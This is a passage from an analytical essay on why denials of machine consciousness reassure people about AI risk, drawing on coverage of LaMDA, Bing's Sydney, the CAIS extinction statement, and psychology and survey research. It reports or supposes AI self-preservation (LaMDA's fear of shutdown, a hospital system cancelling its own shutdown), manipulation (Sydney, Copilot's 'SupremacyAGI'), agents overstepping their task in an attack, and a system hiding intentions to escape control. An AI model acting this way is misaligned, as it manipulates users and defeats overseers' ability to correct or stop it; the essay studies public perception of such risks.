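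This evidence only partly supports the third link. Some of the most famous AI stories use the awakening plot, and most Americans have seen at least one film about AI. It is plausible that the plot makes the dismissal sound complete. But the claim that danger in fiction typically begins with an awakening rests on impressions, and famous films contradict it. There is also no direct evidence that viewers remember the awakening better than the missiles. The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues come closest, but their office assistant, Corion, had feelings from the start, so they did not test the effect of an awakening.

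The *Terminator* films would make a good test of this explanation. Researchers could show one group Reese's speech from the 1984 film, in which the computer gets smart, and another group the speech from the 1991 film, in which it becomes self-aware. Both groups would then read the same warning about AI, followed by an expert's statement that machines are not conscious. If the awakening plot leads people to link danger with consciousness, the statement should reassure the 1991 group more than the 1984 group.

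## News coverage that made sentience the issue

Reporters decide what a story is about, though they can't invent an awakening as a screenwriter can. Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and suggest what the issue is about. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to keep its operating theatres busy. A technician schedules an overnight shutdown for maintenance, and the system cancels it because the theatres would stand idle. One newspaper reports that the system pursued the wrong goal, and its readers wonder who set the goal and what else the system can cancel. Another reports that the system came alive and refused to let anyone switch it off, and its readers wonder whether it was afraid. If an expert then explains that the software feels nothing, that answers the second newspaper's readers but doesn't tell the first newspaper's readers what else the system can cancel.

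The fourth link in the proposed explanation is that journalists tend to tell the second kind of story. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2022.

### The engineer and the chatbot

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was Google's system for building chatbots. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began talking to it in the autumn of 2021 to test whether it used discriminatory language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the Washington Post story that made Lemoine famous, describes how he noticed the chatbot talking about its rights and came to believe that it was a person. In April 2022 he shared a document with Google executives, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, in which he called LaMDA possibly the most intelligent thing people had ever made, then asked, "But is it sentient?" Lemoine had treated intelligence and sentience as separate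 questions, and the coverage that followed was mostly about sentience.

Two executives looked into Lemoine's claim and rejected it. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and on 11 June the Post published its story. Lemoine also published the transcript of his "interview" with LaMDA. He and a collaborator had combined several chat sessions and edited some of their own questions, but he wrote that they had not edited any of LaMDA's answers. Many reports quoted a passage in which LaMDA's answers described a very deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death for me".

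Tiku had tried LaMDA herself. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that it had told her what she wanted to hear. That seems right, but it is also a good reason to distrust what LaMDA had told him.

Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. Experts were harsher. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reported that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts" and told Metz, in *No, Google's AI is not sentient*, that LaMDA was a glorified version of a phone's autocomplete. Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July. *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA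 AI chatbot is sentient* (Washington Examiner) reported that the company said he had persistently violated its data security policies and that it had found his claims "wholly unfounded".

### How "no" became the reassuring answer

In his last message to about 200 colleagues, Lemoine called LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asked them to look after it. He wasn't warning anyone about it, but people who wrote about him raised the idea of danger. Johnson (2022) wrote in *Google Engineer Makes Alarming Claim About Chatbot* that if Lemoine was right, it might be "step one of a sci-fi nightmare" that critics of AI had long warned about. In *Google Hasn't Started the Robocalypse Yet*, Mello (2022) defined the Robocalypse as the time when machines "become sentient and start to dominate humans" and added that it had worried Stephen Hawking. Davies had pointed out six years earlier that Hawking's warnings never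 mentioned consciousness.

When LaMDA said it was afraid of being turned off, reporters asked whether the fear was real. Someone worried about loss of control would instead want to know whether the system could do anything to stay on. LaMDA couldn't, because it could do little besides write replies, but a more capable system might be able to. Johnson repeated the Guardian's comparison with HAL, which was also afraid of disconnection, but HAL was dangerous because it controlled the ship.

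Once people equate sentience with danger, denying that an AI is sentient sounds like saying it is safe. An editorial in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) began by telling readers not to unplug their computers, because Lemoine's claim did not mean that "an attack of the cyborgs" was imminent. Inverse offered similar reassurance in the headline *Relax, Google's LaMDA chatbot is nowhere near sentient*. NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* opened with the question "Can artificial intelligence come alive?" and then cited experts who said that it hadn't.

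Most of these writers still gave their readers something to worry about. The Inverse article ended with scams, such as a chatbot posing as someone's mother to ask for their Social Security number. The Inquirer's editorial moved on to jobs lost to automation. Malik (2022), in *Fantasy fears and real issues*, reprinted an Observer column whose original headline told readers to forget sentience and worry about AI copying human bias. Timnit Gebru, who used to lead Google's work on AI ethics with Margaret Mitchell, complained that the controversy was taking attention from harms AI was already causing. Chatham House's *Intelligence is dead* (2022) warned that treating AI as human could lead the public into "asking the wrong questions". Someone who read to the end of an article therefore often came away with a different worry, but usually not about losing control of AI.

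It also isn't clear what the experts were denying, because the definitions of "sentient" varied. The Inquirer took it to mean that a program "can think and has feelings". Marcus defined it as being aware of yourself in the world. In Mello's article, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute defined it as consciousness or awareness, and added that a program could in theory "behave quite intelligently" without it. A reader using Sanchez's definition would learn nothing about the danger from hearing that LaMDA wasn't sentient, but a reader of the Inquirer would conclude that LaMDA couldn't think, which is a much better reason to feel safe.

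The comparison with autocomplete similarly implied both that LaMDA felt nothing and that it was doing something rather simple, so readers who felt reassured in 2022 may have been responding to the claim about its abilities. That claim was a fair reason not to fear a chatbot then, though it is a poor one now that language models have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The coverage can't show whether the claim about LaMDA's feelings added to the reassurance.

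Some people apparently concluded that AI is not dangerous because it is not sentient. BBC Science Focus' *AI becoming sentient is risky, but that's not the big threat* attributes this conclusion to some leaders in AI, including Yann LeCun, though it summarizes LeCun's view rather than quoting him. The same article names discrimination, disinformation and inequality as problems that AI is already causing without being sentient, so its readers had at least part of a reply to the dismissal.

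### Bing and the extinction statement

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, talked for two hours with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times. It told him that it loved him, that he should leave his wife, and that it wanted to be alive. The newspaper put the wish to be alive in the headline of the transcript. In the accompanying column, Roose wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient, but he feared that such systems would learn to influence people and might persuade some of them to do harm. A reader who saw only the headline would have taken this for another story about a machine becoming conscious.

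Three months later, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Viruses and nuclear weapons are dangerous without being conscious, so the comparison draws attention away from machine minds. The headlines in The New York Times and on the BBC's website kept the word "extinction" and did not mention sentience. Running a still from *The Terminator* above the story would have brought back the idea of a conscious machine, but finding out how many editors did so would require a count of the pictures.

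Coverage of the statement tests the fourth link more directly than coverage of LaMDA does. Reporters could hardly have left sentience out of the LaMDA story, because Lemoine's claim was about sentience. The signatories' claim was about danger, and at least two of the largest news organisations reported it that way.

### Five minutes of video

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a message of this kind changes what people believe. They made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. In November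 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| "Cognitive", such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional", such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
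| "Physiological", such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were inferring more than the narrator told them. It appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people, who rated ten of the capacities.

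The "emotional" group matters most to the dismissal because it includes free will, self-awareness and intentions, which a machine would seem to need in order to turn on its makers. A short video raised people's ratings of these capacities in language models, so years of headlines about machines coming alive might have done the same. But people who had just watched the companion video still gave an average rating of 2.15 out of 7. Most of them had apparently become only a little less sure that language models lack these capacities.

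The machine video is closer to what the experts did in 2022, when they explained that LaMDA only predicts words. It did not lower the emotional or cognitive ratings below those of people who had watched nothing, though only the cognitive ratings had much room to fall. Viewers did feel more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48). If explaining how a chatbot works can make people feel better about it without changing what sort of mind they think it has, some of the calm that followed the LaMDA rebuttals may have had nothing to do with consciousness.

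Chen and colleagues did not ask about danger, and people can like language models while fearing what they might become. They measured the effect of a single message immediately after people saw it. In the second study, people also answered factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot, and the video they had watched made no overall difference to how often they accepted its answers. Beliefs about a machine's mind may be easy to change partly because so little depends on them.

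### Where reporters got the idea

People at AI companies also helped make sentience the issue. Two days before the Post's story, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who had rejected Lemoine's claim, argued in The Economist that neural networks were making strides towards consciousness. That February, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had written on Twitter that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Gebru told Metz that Lemoine was a victim of companies' claims that conscious or general AI was near.

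Some of the people who warn about AI have also helped make sentience the issue. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Ward, in the Gentleman's Journal, quotes him as saying that AI systems "could get more intelligent than us and could decide to take over", perhaps within five years. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, according to Prospect, he called an estimate of more than 10 per cent for the chance of human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". Hinton also thinks that today's AI is conscious, a suspicion that very few cognitive scientists share, as Philip Ball notes in the same Prospect article.

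Hinton's fear of a takeover is based on the machines' intelligence, so he could drop his view about consciousness and still give the warning. A television viewer can't easily tell that and, having heard both claims from him, may combine them into the theory that the machines are conscious and will therefore take over. A neuroscientist who then says that chatbots feel nothing will seem to that viewer to have refuted the warning as well.

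Coxon made his own case a little harder when he said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026) that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". He was warning that AI would become smart enough to kill people, which is also how the soldier in the 1984 film describes the danger. But most people who hear "Terminator" could instead remember the self-aware Skynet of the sequel.

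### The replies to Coxon

Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained in Fortune that Coxon hadn't said what people should do about it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarized statements by Coxon and two colleagues as concerns about "out-of-control AI". These writers took the warning as it was meant. Some of the opinion pieces that followed mentioned sentience, though it is easy to overstate how much they depended on it.

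The TechCentral.ie columnist who answered Coxon comes closest to a purely consciousness-based dismissal. The columnist argues that AI lacks a mind and so can't decide anything, then claims that it can't reason and has no memory or mental model of the world. Those are mostly claims about what AI can do, so a reader might expect evidence to count against them. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The columnist says that whatever these systems do is "brute force computation, not thinking". That may be true, but if no achievement could count as reasoning, the claim that AI can't reason doesn't rule out any achievement, including a harmful one.

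Even this column bases only part of its argument on whether AI has a mind. Much of it argues that AI companies are running out of ways to make money and want regulation that keeps new competitors out. It also allows that some laboratory might have an AI that threatens humanity, on the grounds that anything is possible. The columnist thinks politicians took fright because they half remembered some science-fiction films, so the column uses the films to explain fear of AI rather than reassurance about it. A second TechCentral.ie article, *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, does not discuss minds. It criticises the companies for asking governments to take responsibility while pushing for more data centres and less regulation.

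Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that AI depends on power, cooling, chips and technicians, so in most scenarios people could stop a hostile system by cutting off one of these. It adds that a real superintelligence would know that it needed humanity. The author expects AI to turn out to be an expensive disappointment. The headline, however, reads like a denial that AI will become conscious, and the opening supports that impression by comparing people who talk to chatbots with early humans who see a mirror and imagine a consciousness behind the glass.

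That objection may underrate a system that hides its intentions until it no longer needs the technicians, but it concerns capability and would apply equally to a conscious machine. The author even accepts Bostrom's paper-clip case, and worries most about "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives". Someone who read only the headline would have concluded that the danger was a machine becoming conscious, which wasn't going to happen, and would have missed the article's point that a machine can do harm without consciousness.

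Ball's article in Prospect is also easy to misclassify because it mentions souls, consciousness and Hinton's unpopular opinion. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who says people see consciousness where it doesn't exist because chatbots use language. But Ball uses this to explain why the public so readily believes the AI industry's account of its own products. He says the real counter-argument is about "the framing", meaning that the industry has set the terms of the debate and drawn attention away from harms such as lost jobs and disinformation.

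In July, before Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan published *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* in Persuasion. Kaplan attacks three ideas: that intelligence is measurable and machines can overtake people on it, that AI can improve itself without limit, and that it will develop goals of its own. He answers the last by writing that nobody needs to fear AI "waking up" and deciding to eliminate humanity, because AIs "don't 'want' anything at all". Kaplan never argues that wanting requires consciousness, although his claim sounds like Searle. His reason is that computers do what people instruct them to do, and that anything else they do is a bug.

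The loss-of-control argument starts from a system that fails to carry out its makers' intentions, so calling that failure a bug doesn't make the problem smaller, and a bug in a very capable system could be very hard to fix. Kaplan, writing the day after the news of the Hugging Face attack, took the attack as proof that AI sticks to its assigned task, but METR later found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. His article does show how far the vocabulary of awakening has spread, since he uses it to deny something his opponents hadn't claimed. One reader who agreed with him was still worried, commenting that the central danger might be "an AI that never wakes up at all" in the hands of a state that answers to nobody.

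### How common the frame is

All of these examples come from stories that people remember or that someone went looking for, so they are a poor guide to the news in general. Techdirt's *Google AI Fracas Shows How The Modern Ad-Based Press Tends To Devalue* complains that the press "routinely" portrays AI as a few steps from Skynet or HAL, but gives no count. It also guesses that the articles debunking Lemoine reached a fraction of the people who saw the original claim. If that is true, it would weaken the explanation that the denial reassured the public.

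For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had online workers code paragraphs about AI from 30 years of The New York Times, ending in 2016. The workers recorded how optimistic each paragraph was and which hopes and fears it raised. Fear of losing control of AI had its own category, and it grew in the later years of the sample. So at least one major newspaper was printing that fear well before LaMDA. Supporting the fourth link would also require a count of how many of those paragraphs described the machine becoming conscious, which the study's categories don't provide.

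News coverage clearly linked AI risk to sentience in June 2022, when sentience was the main story and several writers treated it as the first step towards catastrophe. The link was weaker in coverage of the warnings themselves. The best-known reports of the 2023 statement and of Coxon's resignation presented them as warnings about extinction and control, so a reader who thought they were about machine minds probably got that idea elsewhere.

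## Why an expert's denial seemed to settle the matter

Some readers may have linked AI risk to consciousness on their own. Psychologists have found that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. If this happens with AI, someone can fully understand a warning about loss of control and still feel reassured when a philosopher or a physicist says that machines are not conscious.

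### Answering an easier question

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out this idea, which they called attribute substitution, in a 2002 book chapter, *Representativeness Revisited*. In his Nobel lecture that year, Kahneman gave the example of someone who wants to know what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. A person who doesn't know the figure can still tell whether quick break-ups come easily to mind, and may report that impression as if it were an estimate. This can happen when the question is hard, a related question is easy to answer, and the person doesn't notice that they have answered the easier one.

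Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a strict test in 1973. They wrote a short sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was clever, orderly, fond of corny puns and not much interested in other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that the sketch was written when Tom was still at school and was based on personality tests of doubtful value.

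With evidence that poor, the sensible guess is a field with many students. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the less popular fields, but the psychology students still ranked those fields as most likely. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by resemblance, where 1 would be an exact match. They had been asked how likely each field was, but had judged how well Tom fitted it. Cheng, Fong and colleagues later repeated a related experiment with 1,032 people, and the results for its best-known character, Linda, supported the same explanation.

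Another experiment in Kahneman's lecture suggests how news coverage might encourage substitution. Students were asked how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. Their answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Apparently the students were still thinking about their love lives when they reached the happiness question, and judged their happiness accordingly.

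A newspaper reader might make this substitution after seeing a warning about AI and wondering whether such a system could cause a catastrophe. The answer depends on how well the system plans, what it can reach over the internet, and whether anyone could stop it in time, and the reader knows none of this. Whether the system is conscious feels like an easier question, even though philosophers haven't settled it, because the reader has an impression from talking to a chatbot or remembers what an expert said. The answer seems to be no, so the reader relaxes without noticing that it answers a different question. Headlines about sentience could have the same effect as the dating question, because they bring up consciousness before the reader has thought about danger.

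People seem to find the question of consciousness fairly easy when it concerns existing systems. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, at least three-quarters of the public who estimated the chance that AI already had subjective experience put it at 25% or lower. Respondents were less sure about the future. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

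Nobody seems to have tested whether this applies to AI, so it is still a hypothesis. The method from the Tom W. experiment would suit it well. One group could rank twenty AI systems by how conscious they seem, another by how capable they are, and a third by how likely they are to escape human control. If the third ranking followed the consciousness ranking even where the capability ranking conflicted with it, that would be good evidence of substitution.

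Such a test might find that people use some other easy question instead. Kahneman's lecture describes work by the psychologist Paul Slovic on how people judge a technology's drawbacks and benefits by whether they feel good or bad about it. Someone who finds ChatGPT pleasant could conclude that AI is safe without thinking about consciousness. Someone else may judge AI by the last silly mistake ChatGPT made. People also don't base every hard judgement about AI on whether it seems conscious. In Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's quiz, people took ChatGPT's advice more often if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it was conscious.

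Question substitution also differs from the mishearing in the fifth link of the explanation. A person who mishears Coxon thinks he predicted that a machine would wake up, whereas a person who substitutes one question for another could repeat his warning accurately and would still feel better on learning that AI has no feelings. Kahneman says that people who notice a substitution change their answer or give it up. A one-line reminder that the warning doesn't depend on consciousness should therefore undo the reassurance, whether it came from mishearing or substitution. The reminder shouldn't affect people who have thought about it and believe that only a conscious machine could be dangerous.

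### A tape recorder on CNN

Journalists sometimes present an expert's answer as if it addressed a different question. In August 2023 the CNN host Fareed Zakaria interviewed Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist with a new book about quantum computing. The transcript (CNN, 2023) shows that Zakaria asked for his "take" on chatbots. Kaku said that the media were "hyperventilating" over them, that they would make people more productive, and that people dwelt on the negative side because they were afraid. He called a chatbot "a glorified tape recorder" that splices together pieces of the web and doesn't understand what is true or false. The conversation then moved to quantum computers. Neither man mentioned extinction, loss of control or consciousness.

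In CNN's written report, *AI fears overblown?*, Rothenberg begins by saying that the public's anxiety over AI is misguided, according to Kaku. "Misguided" was Rothenberg's word, and it is a fair paraphrase of part of what Kaku said, since he plainly thought people were overreacting. But Kaku never said which fears he meant, so readers who feared losing their jobs and readers who feared extinction could both suppose he was talking about theirs.

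A writer for TechSpot removed the ambiguity by describing Kaku as another scientist who had joined the debate on AI's potential to destroy humanity and who considered people's fears of this misguided. The article also described the extinction statement from that May and listed Yann LeCun as someone who agreed with Kaku. In two steps, a remark about how chatbots work had become an expert's verdict on human extinction. Fortune (2023) stayed closer to what Kaku said, covering the same interview as a complaint that the frenzy over chatbots could overshadow quantum computing.

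Kaku's comparison of chatbots to tape recorders implies that they can't plan, as well as that they don't understand. If the comparison were accurate, nobody would need to worry about a chatbot taking over. But it was a claim about what chatbots could do in 2023, and it doesn't cover whatever companies might build later. One AI expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that people who warn of it are talking only about large language models.

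### Penrose's "however"

In the Windows Central article about Penrose, journalist Kevin Okemwa first asks whether AI will eventually gain consciousness. He then reports that Roman Yampolskiy, the safety researcher who collected objections to AI risk, puts the probability that AI will end humanity at 99.999999%. Okemwa begins the next sentence with "However" and writes that, according to Penrose, AI will not become conscious. The "However" makes sense only if Yampolskiy's estimate depended on machines becoming conscious. Yampolskiy had rejected the idea that the risk depends on consciousness years earlier, in his answer to the objection "AI Can't be Conscious".

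Okemwa writes that Penrose based his view on Gödel's theorem. Because Okemwa isn't a mathematician, he quotes an explanation of the theorem from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Few of his readers could have checked the argument either. Most had to rely on the phrase "Nobel laureate" in the headline, although Penrose won his prize for work on black holes.

But Okemwa goes on to describe how users got Copilot to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand their worship. The chatbot wrote that it had surpassed human intelligence, become self-aware and set out to enslave humanity. Okemwa finishes by wondering what would happen if people could no longer control the technology. He seems to have been both worried and reassured about the same thing, a machine becoming conscious. The article is good evidence that one journalist connected Yampolskiy's warning with machine consciousness, but it doesn't show how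 his readers took it.

### Authority from another field

People judge a claim partly by who makes it, which psychologists call source credibility. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure statements written to sound profound, attributing each to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. As *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* summarises the result, people around the world found the scientist's statement more profound, and the difference was largest among atheists. Since the statements were meaningless, the difference can only have come from who was said to have made them. Most newspaper readers would probably find a sentence about Gödel's theorem and the mind about as obscure as those statements.

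That experiment compared scientists with gurus, so it can't show whether people trust a physicist on a subject outside physics. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) came closer to testing this in *Trusting the experts*. In their study, 397 people played an online quiz in groups of about ten, with questions on geography, art, languages and estimating weights. Players could answer a question themselves or copy someone else. In the second round, those who wanted to copy could choose what to see about the other players. The researchers measured a player's prestige by how many times others had copied that player in the first round.

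Players overwhelmingly preferred to see prestige from the topic at hand. For a geography question, for example, they chose to see prestige in geography rather than in art. When the only alternative was a random identification number, they did use prestige from another topic, but they copied someone on only 7% of the questions, compared with 14% to 20% when they had better information.

These results suggest that people give little weight to a physicist's opinion on AI if they can see a more relevant expert and recognise them as one. The quiz made this easy because every topic had a label and the players had already tried each topic. Brand and colleagues suggest that someone who knows little about science may class both a physicist and a biologist as "scientists". Viewers of Zakaria's programme also had no second guest to compare with Kaku.

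Okemwa's readers had two experts to choose from, and which one looked relevant depended on the question. Yampolskiy was the specialist on whether people can keep control of AI, a subject on which Penrose was an outsider. But Penrose had written two famous books on whether machines can be conscious. By presenting AI risk as a question about consciousness, a journalist can make an expert on consciousness seem like the right person to judge the danger.

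Dreksler and colleagues asked nearly 500 members of the public whose opinions and expertise should count in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. Technical AI experts came first, with 78% calling them very or extremely important, followed by AI ethics experts (77%) and neuroscientists and psychologists (73%). Only 54% said the same of philosophers of mind, who study this question, and 48% said it of the AI system itself.

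That question left out physicists, and it was about who can recognise subjective experience, not who can judge the risk from AI. It was also about whose view should matter, which may differ from whose view changes people's minds. But if the ratings are any guide, a denial from Searle would persuade people less than one from an engineer who builds chatbots. The engineer's denial would also be harder to separate from the question of danger, because a listener who trusts engineers on both subjects has little reason to ask which one they are discussing.

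### What some of Searle's readers concluded

A few people wrote about their reactions to Searle's 2014 review. Peter Levine, an associate dean at Tufts University who studies civic life, fits the explanation best. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, he concludes that the best computers are no more likely to rise up than the best tables and chairs, because computers "won't want anything". He suggests putting these worries aside and concentrating on evils that people cause, such as climate change and terrorism.

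Levine tested Searle's claim himself, though he said he was not learned on the topic. He raised an objection that he thought Searle had not directly addressed, that consciousness might arise in any sufficiently complex computer, and answered it by asking why a mouse would then be conscious when his laptop was not. This was a sensible way to check whether computers are conscious, but he didn't ask about Bostrom's main concern, whether a computer that wants nothing could still do something terrible in carrying out its instructions. That might be question substitution. But Levine stated his reason, that a machine has to want power before it can take it, so he may just have held a premise that Bostrom would reject.

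Ned O'Gorman, who reviewed Searle's essay for The Hedgehog Review, agreed that computers have no inner life but wasn't reassured. He wrote that people already behave as though computers do have one, and that the resulting harm depends little on whether the intelligence is real. He was worried about how people treat computers, not about machines escaping control.

Another reader took the review to an online forum where many members consider AI a serious danger, and asked whether the members were wasting their time if Searle was right. One member replied that Searle's arguments were not very relevant to the work, then looked up the review and found its answer to that objection unconvincing. These people all cared enough about a long book review to write about it in public, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how common each reaction was.

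### Who a denial could reassure

An expert's denial that AI is conscious can be news only to people who think it might be, and those people have some reason to doubt the expert. Many Americans think ChatGPT is at least somewhat conscious, especially if they use it often. A regular user who senses a mind in the chatbot may trust that impression over a philosopher who seems never to have talked to one. The denial should calm these users only if they defer to the expert.

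Most people already doubted that AI was conscious, but an expert might still have supplied the step from "not conscious" to "not dangerous". Levine presumably knew before he read Searle that his laptop had no feelings. The review gave him the further conclusion that computers would therefore never rise up. In a story like Okemwa's, the word "However" makes the same step, and readers may not notice it. Searle and Penrose have the least authority on this step, because it concerns what machines will do.

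People new to the subject are probably the easiest to persuade, in either direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Of those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, and the survey didn't measure the effect of denying that AI is conscious. But if one evening can make newcomers more worried, a confident denial might make other newcomers less worried.

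### Which experts to trust about the risk

Deferring to experts is often reasonable, because nobody has time to check everything. Even expertise from another field is worth something. In a quiz run by Brand and colleagues, people who did well on one topic tended to do fairly well on the others, so copying a player with prestige in a different topic was better than copying at random. A distinguished physicist's opinion about AI is probably better than a random stranger's, but it becomes a poor guide when people give it as much weight as a specialist's opinion even though specialists are available.

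Assessing AI risk requires people who know how training shapes what AI systems do, how the systems behave in tests, how hard it is to keep a skilled intruder out of a computer network, and how quickly companies and governments can react. Philosophers of mind can help with one part of the assessment, which is whether any of the abilities a dangerous system would need depends on consciousness.

Building AI doesn't automatically make someone an expert on its dangers either. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academic researchers. Instrumental convergence is a central step in the loss-of-control argument, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always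 turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, and some make a career of it. Only about one in ten of those invited took part. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so not knowing the vocabulary didn't stop most of them from taking the danger seriously. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI "will develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies".

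AI experts disagree about the risk, so deferring to them can't settle the matter. But anyone can check, without technical knowledge, whether an expert is answering the question at hand. Kaku was asked about chatbots and Penrose was talking about consciousness, and neither had said whether people could control a more capable AI.

The fifth link is that people hear the warnings as claims about machine minds, and some writers do. Okemwa put an extinction estimate into a discussion of consciousness, and Levine took the worry to be that computers would develop a will to govern people. It is unclear how many readers do the same, because no survey seems to have asked people to explain the warnings in their own words.

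The sixth link is that a denial of machine minds then seems to refute the warnings. This follows directly for anyone who believes that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious. Most of the public didn't think AI needs subjective experience to gain wealth or win votes, so the denial would have to persuade them in some other way. Question substitution is a plausible explanation, but nobody has yet shown that it happens with AI. Misplaced trust is another. Judging by the quiz, people are fairly good at avoiding it when they can see who the relevant expert is, but a television interview with one guest doesn't give them that chance.

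## How many people the dismissal persuaded

The dismissal persuaded someone only if they would be more worried about AI had they not heard it. A man who isn't worried about AI may believe that machines feel nothing. If a pollster asks why he isn't worried, he may mention this belief, or he may say that climate change is more urgent. If he also heard a physicist say on television that chatbots understand nothing, the interview may have calmed him, or he may have been calm already and soon forgotten it.

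Nobody seems to have measured how many people changed their views because an expert denied that machines have minds. Surveys have measured whether people believe AI is conscious, and in 2024 most Americans doubted that any AI was. At least one study has asked people why they rejected a warning. Peter Levine endorsed Searle's conclusion in writing, but he may not have been worried about computers before he read the review.

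### The reasons people gave

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. For a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it asked 1,101 other US adults whether they agreed with the statement and then had them briefly explain why. One researcher sorted the explanations from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. An answer could count under more than one theme.

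| Theme | Share of the 342 | People (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 |

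The consciousness-based dismissal falls mostly in the survey's "not capable" category, where the typical answer was that AI would not be sentient or have emotions. One person wrote, "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." Another thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because "they don't experience actual emotion". The 17 people in this category made up 1.5% of everyone who took the survey. Fewer than 17 may have given the dismissal as their reason, since some were talking about ability, such as one who said that AI was nowhere near powerful enough to be dangerous.

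Other people with the same thought may have ended up under a different theme. Someone in the "control" group wrote that humans made and programmed AI and that "it has no conscience", which may have meant consciousness. Adding everyone who mentioned control or science fiction gives at most about 57 people, or 5% of the sample. That count is generous because in most of the published answers about control, people said that AI does what it is programmed to do or that rules will keep it safe.

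The 80 or so people who said that AI would not cause extinction are harder to classify, because many gave no further reason. About five of them also said that AI wasn't capable. If all the rest were relying on the unstated idea that machines have no minds, which seems very unlikely, they and the "not capable" group would total about 92 people, or 8% of the sample.

These figures are rough. Rethink Priorities recruited people through an online panel and did not weight the answers to match the population, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. Only 17 people were in the category, so chance could have produced a result of 3% or 8% instead of 5%. Nobody sorted the explanations given by people who were undecided about the statement, and some of those people may also have had doubts about machine minds. The statement also encourages people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war,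 which probably explains part of the 36% who said other things mattered more.

People are also not very good at knowing why they believe things, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. A respondent who finds the idea of extinction by computer absurd may look for a respectable reason and cite consciousness, which would make the dismissal look more influential than it was. Another may have stopped worrying about AI years ago after reading an article about LaMDA, forgotten the article, and written that climate change is more urgent, which would make the dismissal look less influential than it was. No respondent credits a philosopher or a physicist in the published answers, but nobody asked them where their reasons had come from.

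### Concern has risen

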